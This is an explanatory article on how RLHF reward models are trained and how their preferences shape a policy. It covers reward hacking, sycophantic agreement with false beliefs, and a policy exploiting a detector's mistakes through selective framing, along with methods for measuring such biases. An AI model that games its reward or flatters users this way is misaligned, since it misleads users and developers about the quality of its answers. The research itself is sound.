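# How to find out what a reward model rewards, and what it teaches a language model

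## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce responses that score highly. The score stands in for human judgement, but nobody writes down which properties of a response raise it. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. Nobody at the company had asked for the habit, but one of several reward signals had favoured it.

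### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on human-written example answers. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone there is no single right answer to write. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. In RLHF, an annotator therefore sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one, which gives a preference pair.

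Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that this was as of its last update and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer, more cautious and more polite. The label doesn't record which of these properties led to the choice, so a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward any of them.

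The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the reward. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are 3.2 and 1.7, their difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators choose the first response 82% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.70 if the annotator chose the second, and the less expected choice also changes the parameters more.

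Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if you like, and it cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss. Rewards of 103.2 and 101.7 would fit the annotators' choices as well as 3.2 and 1.7 do, and comparison data can't determine which pair is right. So if a piece of code gets a reward of 4 and a poem written for a different prompt gets 1, that doesn't show that the code is the better response. A researcher who compares the average reward of all responses with bulleted lists to the average of all responses without them may be measuring differences between the prompts rather than the effect of lists. Rewards are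 comparable only between responses to the same prompt, where a difference of 1.5 points means predicted odds of about 4.5 to 1 that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response.

Developers build most reward models from a pretrained language model. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a scalar head, a small linear layer that reads the network's activations at the last token of the response and outputs one number. The reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of those activations and η is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, each list has 4,096 entries. Training normally changes the whole network along with the head. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers go through the comparison data only once, because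 further passes lead to overfitting. The design doesn't require the network to keep correctness, politeness and length separate, since they all contribute to the same sum.

### Training the policy against the score

The reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, generates responses, or rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each rollout, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats with new rollouts, often for thousands of batches. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many early systems used, limits how much each update can change the policy.

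In the simplest algorithms of this family, a single score for the whole response scales the update for every token in it, so a phrase in a high-scoring response becomes more probable whether or not it contributed to the score. Over many rollouts, chance associations between phrases and scores tend to cancel out, but a phrase that regularly appears in high-scoring responses keeps becoming more probable.

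If developers maximise the reward and nothing else, the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, meaning the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt x as

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)).

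Here π is the policy, π_base is the base policy, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses that π generates. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) over π's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often generates responses that π_base would almost never generate. Lambert describes this kind of penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

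The parameter β measures optimisation pressure. A larger β reduces the penalty for drifting from the base policy, so the policy can drift further to raise its score. If training makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the base policy, the penalty is the logarithm of 10 divided by β, which is about 2.3 points of reward at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 10. Many papers instead use β for the coefficient in front of the KL term, which is the inverse of β as defined here, so a large β in those papers means weak pressure. Liu and colleagues call that coefficient τ.

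A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt drops out of this objective too, since it raises the average reward of every policy by the same amount. Multiplying all rewards by two has the same effect as halving β. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response grows exponentially with its reward.

### Four things that can come apart

A chatbot's frequent use of bulleted lists doesn't by itself show that people like them, because there can be differences between what annotators prefer, what the reward model scores highly, what the policy learns and what the developer wanted.

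Annotators' preferences depend on who the annotators are and what question they answer. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted written criteria from two reward models at OpenAI. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew the company's policies better. According to these criteria, the first model rewarded concrete deliverables more than accuracy, and preferred a confident tone that accepts the user's premise. The second rewarded exact answers with few extras and penalised menus of options. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences between the annotators don't account for all of the contrast.

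The reward model's scores can differ from its annotators' preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality, so a model fitted to people who disagree learns a blend of their preferences that may match none of them. The model can also learn to reward an attribute the annotators didn't care about, if that attribute was correlated with correct answers in the data, as caution was in the South African example.

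What the policy learns also differs from what the reward model rewards, because the policy receives rewards only for responses it generates. A reward model might give ten extra points to answers in Latin verse, but if the base policy never writes Latin verse, the points have no effect. The finished chatbot may also have habits that the base policy learned from its training text or from the example answers, and not from the reward.

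A reward model can also miss the developer's intention because, as Sodhi and colleagues put it, "human preferences are not automatically human intent". They also examined a reward model for web pages that had learned from human raters' comparisons of how the pages looked. It scored a page with broken buttons above another page because the first had a stronger visual layout. The raters may have answered their question well, and the reward model may have reproduced their judgments accurately, but the developer still wanted buttons that work.

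Reward hacking occurs when optimisation drives the policy towards responses that earn a high reward without being correspondingly good. Let u(x, y) be the true value of a response, which nobody observes, and let e(x, y) = r(x, y) − u(x, y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates it. Averaged over the annotators' pairs, e may be close to zero, but optimisation moves the policy towards the responses with the highest rewards, which include those the reward model overrates most. The policy also begins to write responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, where nobody has checked the reward model. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated answers among the results.

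One way to observe this is to score the policy with a second reward model that wasn't used to train it. Lambert reports a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in two, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first. The policy's score from the first model kept rising, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains stopped carrying over to the second. This test can reveal errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not a preference shared by both halves. If the annotators as a group liked long answers, longer answers would raise both scores. Lambert counts stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, and considers it an open question which kind of error in the training process produced them.

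### Judges, rubrics and programs

A reward model fitted to human comparisons is now one of several ways to score responses. In AI feedback, a language model compares responses instead of a person, and developers either fit a reward model to its verdicts or train on them directly. A language model instructed to compare or grade responses is called an LLM judge, and the written criteria it follows are called a rubric. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the length of a response influence its verdict. Such a prompt records what the developer wanted, but developers still need to measure whether length affects the judge's verdicts, as they do with a reward model.

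For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and return a reward of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues note that these verifiable rewards capture a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode tone or style, so they see such rewards as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement. A checker can still affect style indirectly. If responses with numbered steps are correct more often than responses without them, they receive more reward on average, even though the program does not check for numbered steps.

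Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is then implicit in how much more or less likely the policy makes it than the base policy does.

Most black-box methods work on a reward model, a judge with a rubric or a program, because they only require submitting a prompt and a response and reading the score. A judge that only compares pairs returns a win rate instead of a difference in rewards, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts between the two. For example, a win rate of 82% corresponds to a difference of 1.5 points. Methods that examine a scorer's internal activations require access to the network.

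### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better response the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, not by how much. Two reward models might agree on everything except that the second adds 0.5 points to any response with a bulleted list. On a test pair where the correct answer scores 3 points higher than the wrong one, the bonus cannot change the order, so both models get the pair right. But during reinforcement learning, the policy may produce eight answers to one prompt whose rewards differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the bonus then determines which ones become more probable. If the people who labelled the benchmark liked lists, the bonus could also improve the second model's accuracy.

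The choice of test responses also matters. A benchmark contains a fixed set of responses, often from other language models, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. When these responses differ substantially, accuracy on the benchmark can be a misleading guide to accuracy in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) avoids this problem by defining accuracy on the training prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark, found that accuracy was a good guide for best-of-N sampling, where the policy stays unchanged and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. For RLHF training, it describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient.

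Graders with similar benchmark accuracy can have very different effects on the models they train. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable accuracy on three common benchmarks. Each was used to train the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions. With Qwen3-14B as the grader, the policy kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. With RRM-32B, its average on those tests collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark scores and reward curves would have had no warning. The comparison covers one pair of graders and one policy, so it does not establish how often this happens.

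## When a reward preference changes what the policy writes

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to what a policy will learn, because training acts on the scores of the policy's own responses. Shapira and colleagues derived formulas that predict the change in how often a policy produces an attribute, such as a closing question or agreement with a false claim. The formulas use the base policy, the rewards of its responses and the optimisation pressure β. They assume that training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and drift from the base policy, which real training only approximates.

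### How training reweights the base policy

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = E_base[exp(β r(x, y))].

Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a weight, exp(βr). Dividing by Z(x), the average weight over the base policy's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log(π_β(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + log Z(x)]. With this expression in place of r, the training objective for any policy π becomes

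(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the only optimum.

In the earlier example, two responses have rewards of 3.2 and 1.7, and annotators choose the first 82% of the time. If the base policy writes only these two responses, equally often, training at β = 1 makes the first e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as the second, so the trained policy also writes it 82% of the time. At β = 2, the first is about 20 times as probable, and the policy writes it 95% of the time. Above β = 1, the policy therefore writes the preferred response more often than annotators would choose it.

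### From single responses to attributes

Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g over a policy's responses is the frequency of the attribute. After training, this frequency is E_base[g · exp(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the old frequency, E_base[g], gives

change in frequency = Cov_base(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses to one prompt. It is positive if responses with the attribute have larger weights, on average, than responses without it. The formula also works for attributes that vary by degree, such as word count.

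For a yes/no attribute with frequency p under the base policy, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over responses with the attribute and m₀ is the average over responses without it. In terms of odds, training multiplies p/(1 − p) by m₁/m₀.

If β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β · Cov_base(g, r). For a yes/no attribute, this equals β · p(1 − p) · Δ, where Δ is the reward gap, the mean reward of responses with the attribute minus the mean reward of responses without it.

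The factor p(1 − p) applies to each prompt separately, and is largest at a frequency of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. An attribute that appears in half of all responses might appear in half of the responses to each prompt, in which case a reward gap can change its frequency a lot. Or the policy might always produce it on half of the prompts and never on the others. Then p(1 − p) is zero for every prompt, and training can't change the frequency, whatever the reward model favours. A researcher who records only the overall frequency can't tell these two cases apart.

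The covariance also doesn't depend on why responses with the attribute score well, so numbered steps can become more common even if the reward model rewards only correctness. To find out whether it responds to the steps themselves, researchers have to compare versions of a response that differ only in whether they use numbered steps.

### How far a rare habit can grow

The formulas are simplest when every response with the attribute gets one reward and every response without it gets another. Then m₁/m₀ equals exp(βΔ), so the ratio depends only on the product of the pressure β and the gap Δ. A product of 1 could come from a gap of 1 point at β = 1 or a gap of 0.1 points at β = 10.

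| Frequency before training | After training, βΔ = 1 | After training, βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 29% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 98% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

For the 2% habit, the odds before training are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by e gives odds of 0.0555, which is a frequency of 5.3%. Multiplying by e³ instead gives odds of 0.41, which is a frequency of 29%. The small-β formula predicts 4.0% and 7.9%, so it correctly predicts an increase in both cases but badly underestimates the second.

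A habit that users barely notice in the base policy can thus become conspicuous, but no amount of optimization pressure will produce a habit that never occurs there. The effect of a given reward gap also depends on how common the habit already is. At βΔ = 3, the 2% habit gains 27 percentage points and the 98% habit gains less than 2.

### Why the average reward can mislead

Rewards usually vary within each group, so a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose 20% of the base policy's responses contain a joke. One joke in ten works and earns 5 points, the others earn −1, and responses without a joke earn 0. Responses with a joke score −0.4 on average, so the reward gap is negative.

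At β = 0.1, m₁ is 0.1 · e^0.5 + 0.9 · e^−0.1, or about 0.98, while m₀ is exactly 1, so jokes fall from 20% of responses to 19.7%. At β = 1, m₁ is 0.1 · e^5 + 0.9 · e^−1, or about 15.2, and jokes appear in 79% of responses. Nearly all of these jokes are high-scoring. The base policy's jokes still have a negative average score, but training has made the few good ones much more probable.

Shapira and colleagues prove the same point with the opposite example. A rare, very high score among the responses without the attribute makes the attribute more common under weak pressure and rarer under strong pressure. They also show that, at any β, the attribute's frequency changes at a rate equal to the covariance between g and r under the policy for that β. In the joke example, this covariance is negative up to a β of about 0.1 and positive afterwards, and jokes exceed their original frequency once β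 passes about 0.185. A reward gap measured before training therefore predicts only the initial direction of change. Developers who save intermediate versions of the policy can measure the gap again on each one.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. If there are no ties for first place,

change in frequency = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)).

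Only the ranking matters here, so a gap of 0.01 points has the same effect as a gap of 10 if both produce the same order. Suppose a habit appears in 2% of the base policy's responses, and every response with it outscores every response without it. The habit then appears in 28% of selected responses at N = 16 and 73% at N = 64. The reversal in the joke example happens here too. Jokes drop to 8% of selected responses at N = 4, because most batches of four contain no successful joke, but from N = 12 onwards they are more common than in the base policy.

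### A test on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues applied the theory to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise, but admits to being unsure. In others the user challenges an answer the assistant has given and asks whether it is sure.

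Three open reward models trained on human comparisons scored 128 responses to each prompt, 64 generated under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to correct it. The models were DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

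They then divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on example answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. Some connection was almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that one model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted whether agreement would rise or fall in responses that another model wrote without those instructions.

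The evidence about reinforcement learning is weaker. The Llama model agreed with users more often after PPO training than before, but that result combines all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether agreement rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative.

The 30–40% figure also needs some care. Some of the measured gap could come from style, because agreeing responses may have been warmer or more assertive than corrections, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Because they instructed the model to agree in exactly half of the responses, the figure doesn't measure how often a model agrees without that instruction. On a prompt where it almost never does, p(1 − p) is close to zero and even a large gap has little effect. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is hardly a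 false belief to correct.

### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

In each pair where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, annotators choose the agreeing response with some probability q, so the log-odds of that choice are log(q/(1 − q)). Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all such pairs if the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

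For instance, if annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair, the gap is log(1.5), or about 0.41 points. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, at β = 5. If 20% of responses agreed before training, 65% would agree after training at β = 5, even though the annotators' preference was mild.

Averaging log-odds can give a different result from averaging percentages. For example, four-fifths of the agreeing responses might each beat a correction 65% of the time, while the remaining fifth, which are absurd, win only 5% of the time. Agreement would then win 53% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds would be about −0.09, so the reward gap would be slightly negative because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. A developer who counts how often annotators prefer an attribute can therefore get the sign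 of the reward gap wrong.

Real annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The result still holds if their bias is large compared with the model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is wrong by 2 percentage points on average, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee a positive gap. A preference of about 55.5% in every pair would give that average. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person may share the mistake in it.

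### The smallest correction

If a developer can recognise the attribute, the simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that has it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the attribute more common on a given prompt:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)).

When rewards are constant within each group and the gap is positive, the penalty λ equals the gap. In the joke example at β = 1, λ is 2.7 points, although the gap is negative. This penalty returns jokes to 20% of responses. It is the same for every joke, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities, and nearly all of the remaining jokes are still good ones. Of all policies that don't increase the attribute, the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce.

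The penalty depends on β and on the prompt, and calculating it for each prompt would take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which keeps agreement from rising on average but allows it to rise on some prompts. They derived this correction but did not test it, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Any such penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's. For example, it might support a false claim through selective framing that the detector classifies as neutral.

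### Predicting a real training run

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests similar ideas on a much larger scale. Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters whose weights it has published. The company wanted to predict, before reinforcement learning began, which behaviours the training would amplify. It measured how common each behaviour was in the starting model and how much better it scored than the alternatives. It borrowed this approach from population genetics, where the spread of a gene depends on its current frequency and selective advantage.

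Reflection trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm generates several responses to the same prompt and expresses each reward as a distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Let p be the share of responses with a behaviour, L = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, and s its selective advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. The equation is

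dL/dt ≈ 2κη · s · p(1 − p),

where t counts batches of training and κη is a constant that stands for the learning speed of the whole recipe. Responses with the behaviour lie (1 − p)s above the group average, and they make up a share p of the group, so each batch raises their log-weight by κη · s · p(1 − p). The alternatives lose the same amount, which accounts for the factor of 2. A behaviour with a positive s spreads, one with a negative s declines, and one with an s near zero stays about as common as it was.

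Reflection measured p and s from a few dozen groups of scored responses before training. It fitted κη on one completed run and used the same value for the others. A companion equation predicts the reward itself: dR/dt = κη · σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. The reward rises quickly while responses to the same prompt get different scores, and stops rising when they score about the same.

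In the main numerical result, the gain that this second equation predicted for each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gain across 318 training runs. Reflection's baseline, the starting model's best score over several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. So the company could predict fairly well which parts of the reward would improve most. The 0.79 correlation doesn't measure how well the company predicted the frequency of particular behaviours.

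Reflection reports that the first equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. It plots the forecasts beside the observed rates but doesn't give the share of forecasts that were correct. The company used the predictions to choose data filters and reward changes, and these suppressed unnecessary Markdown formatting and responses that followed a rigid template.

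The developer tested its own method on runs from the development of one model. Those runs probably shared many prompts, graders and settings, so 318 of them provide less evidence than 318 independent experiments. Another company would have to fit the constant again. The method also measures advantage at the start of training, and as the joke example shows, an advantage can change sign once the policy has shifted. The final model in this comparison is what Reflection calls the alignment teacher. The released version of Beam learned from the output probabilities of this teacher and a second one, so the reward shaped its habits less directly.

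### Where the assumptions fail

Real training stops after a limited number of batches, and this affects rare habits most. In the exponential formula, raising a habit from 0.2% to 50% takes 1.6 times as much pressure as raising it from 2% to 50%. In Reflection's equation, which has an extra factor of p(1 − p), it takes about nine times as many batches. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) explains that the exponential formula describes an idealised update, in which each option's log-weight grows in proportion to its reward. Ordinary gradient updates also scale that growth by how often the policy already produces the option.

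Because of this, a habit can even spread at the expense of an equally rewarded alternative. Suppose a policy uses one opening phrase three times as often as another, and both earn the same above-average reward. Exponential reweighting would keep the ratio at three to one, but *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent doesn't preserve such ratios. In its equations, the more common phrase gains weight faster, so its lead grows despite the equal reward.

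The formulas also treat each prompt as a separate problem, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit rewarded on some prompts can spread to others where it earns no reward. Reflection trained Beam's alignment teacher on tasks in which a simulated user left out necessary information and the model had to ask for it. The model then began to ask unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's goblin metaphors also spread beyond the setting in which they had been rewarded. To predict such changes, developers need to know both how the network scores on each prompt and how it generalises.

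Exploration, the variety of responses the policy tries during training, sets another limit. A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, but a rare habit may never appear in the rollouts. A habit that occurs in 0.1% of responses appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts. When generating rollouts, Reflection also excluded the least likely tokens, which together held about 1% of the probability at each step, so a phrase that always began with one of those tokens would never have appeared. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning mainly concentrated probability on ways of reasoning that the base model already had, and reports a similar dependence on the base model in its own experiments.

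Reflection faced this problem when training the model to decline factual questions it couldn't answer. Its reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining scored better on average than a guess with less than an even chance of being right. But the starting model rarely declined, so the reward would have had little to reinforce. Reflection therefore first fine-tuned the model on example responses, two-thirds of which declined to answer. For reinforcement learning, it then chose questions on which the model's responses earned different rewards, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all score the same.

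Most developers also combine several reward signals. If they add the signals together, the covariances add too, at least under weak pressure. For example, a reward model's preference for long answers has no effect on length if a length penalty cancels it, and Reflection used a length penalty for this purpose. But Reflection also multiplied its preference reward by factors that fell when a grader detected unnecessary follow-up questions or unwarranted refusals. A factor of 0.8 takes 0.18 points from a response that scores 0.9 and 0.06 from one that scores 0.3, so the grader's effect depends on how good the rest of the response is. When signals are multiplied like this, developers have to measure the reward gap on the combined score that training uses, not just on each signal separately.

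## Measuring the preference for a named attribute

Comparing the average rewards of flattering and non-flattering responses can give a badly wrong measure of how much a reward model favours flattery, such as praise for the user's question. Even if every response answers the same prompt, the flattering ones may differ from the others in length, accuracy and many other ways, which can also affect the reward.

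This table uses invented numbers for 100 responses to one prompt. The reward model gives long responses 2 points and short ones 1 point, then adds 0.1 points for flattery.

| | Short responses | Long responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flattery | 10, at 1.1 points | 30, at 2.1 points | 1.85 |
| Without flattery | 45, at 1.0 points | 15, at 2.0 points | 1.25 |

The averages differ by 0.60 points, but flattery contributes only 0.10. The other 0.50 comes from length, since 75% of the flattering responses are long, against 25% of the rest. A larger sample would make the 0.60 more precise but would not remove the effect of length. Comparing responses of similar length would recover the 0.10, but this works only for differences that somebody has thought of and measured. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose negative texts also contain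 more typos, so comparing positive and negative texts partly measures the penalty for typos.

The 0.60 is still the right number for predicting training. If these responses represent the base policy, training at β = 1 raises flattery from 40% to 54%. Without the flattery bonus, flattery would still rise to 52%, because most flattering responses are long. A developer deciding what to repair in the reward model needs the 0.10.

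### Editing one response

To isolate the effect of flattery on the reward, researchers add flattery to a response or remove it, and change nothing else. The reward model scores both versions of this counterfactual pair, and the researchers subtract the reward without flattery from the reward with it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) calls the average of these differences the bias strength.

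An average needs a margin of error. If 400 pairs have an average difference of 0.10 points and a standard deviation of 0.80, the standard error is 0.80/√400, or 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. This calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If they come from only 40 prompts, it is safer to average the differences within each prompt and calculate the interval from those 40 averages.

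Adding an attribute and removing it can have effects of different sizes. A compliment might raise the score of a neutral answer, while deleting one of an answer's five compliments changes little. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately, then weight the effect of adding the attribute by how many responses in the dataset lack it, and the effect of removing it by how many have it.

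Reward scales also differ between models. In Reber and colleagues' examples, one reward model gives film reviews scores such as −7.6 and −5.2, while another, ArmoRM, scores most responses between 0.04 and 0.15. A difference of 0.05 points is trivial for the first model but large for the second, so Reber and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of the rewards before comparing models.

For some attributes, adding a fixed sentence to a response is enough to measure the preference. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an otherwise unchanged response. Their reward models take two responses together, in both orders, and the scores determine which one is preferred. The main example is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes standing in for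 preferences. It chose a comment that began with "I am a woman." over the same comment without a prefix 98.8% of the time. Some of that could be a preference for any first-person opening, but the model also chose "I am a woman." over "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

Even a tiny bonus can produce a win rate near 100% if nothing else differs between the two versions. Kumar and colleagues therefore also took pairs of different comments and added the prefix only to the worse one. The model's accuracy fell 18 percentage points from 79%, so in many comparisons the prefix outweighed the difference between the comments.

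Before preference training, the pretrained models that Kumar and colleagues tested favoured different prefixes. After training on Reddit data, the models all favoured "I am a woman.", which suggests that the preference came mainly from the data. After training on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers, they favoured responses without any prefix. To remove the preference, the researchers added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and kept the original label, so the prefixes had no systematic relation to which response won. The new model's accuracy depended much less on the prefixes, and its accuracy on unmodified pairs barely changed.

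### When a language model does the rewriting

Researchers can't make an answer more complex or less vague by adding a fixed sentence, so they instruct a language model to change only the attribute they're studying. Language models don't reliably leave everything else unchanged. In Reber and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it was supposed to change.

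One film review in one test began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o had to rewrite it to start with a consonant instead of a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling. The new version began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that the reward model deducts 2 points for starting with a vowel, when it had penalised the misspellings.

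RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, adds a second rewrite. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference between their scores is zero, as it should be.

If a response has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. If a response lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. The researcher compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. The average difference between the rewrites with the attribute and those without it is the estimate of the reward model's preference for the attribute.

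To see why the rewriter's traces cancel, write the reward of a rewritten response as a(w) + t. Here w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, a(w) depends on the attribute and on content that the rewriter leaves alone, and t is the effect of the rewriter's traces. The difference between the two rewrites is

[a(1) + t₁] − [a(0) + t₀] = a(1) − a(0) + (t₁ − t₀).

If the rewriter leaves the same kinds of traces when it adds the attribute as when it removes it, t₁ − t₀ averages zero and only the effect of the attribute remains. This also requires that a trace change the score by the same number of points with and without the attribute. Traces can include the rewriter's writing style as well as corrected spelling. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models.

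Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter should have no effect on the reward. As they misspelt more words, both the simple comparison and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. On leading open reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

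RATE can't remove a change that always accompanies the attribute. When GPT-4o rewrote a positive answer about a criminal justice degree to make it negative, it changed what the degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original meaning. The estimate for this answer therefore combines the effect of a negative tone with the effect of saying the opposite. Other answers had no sentiment to reverse, and GPT-4o added the phrase "frustratingly square" to a neutral question about folding clothes. Researchers still have to read a sample of the pairs to check what the rewriter changed.

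### Edits that reverse a choice

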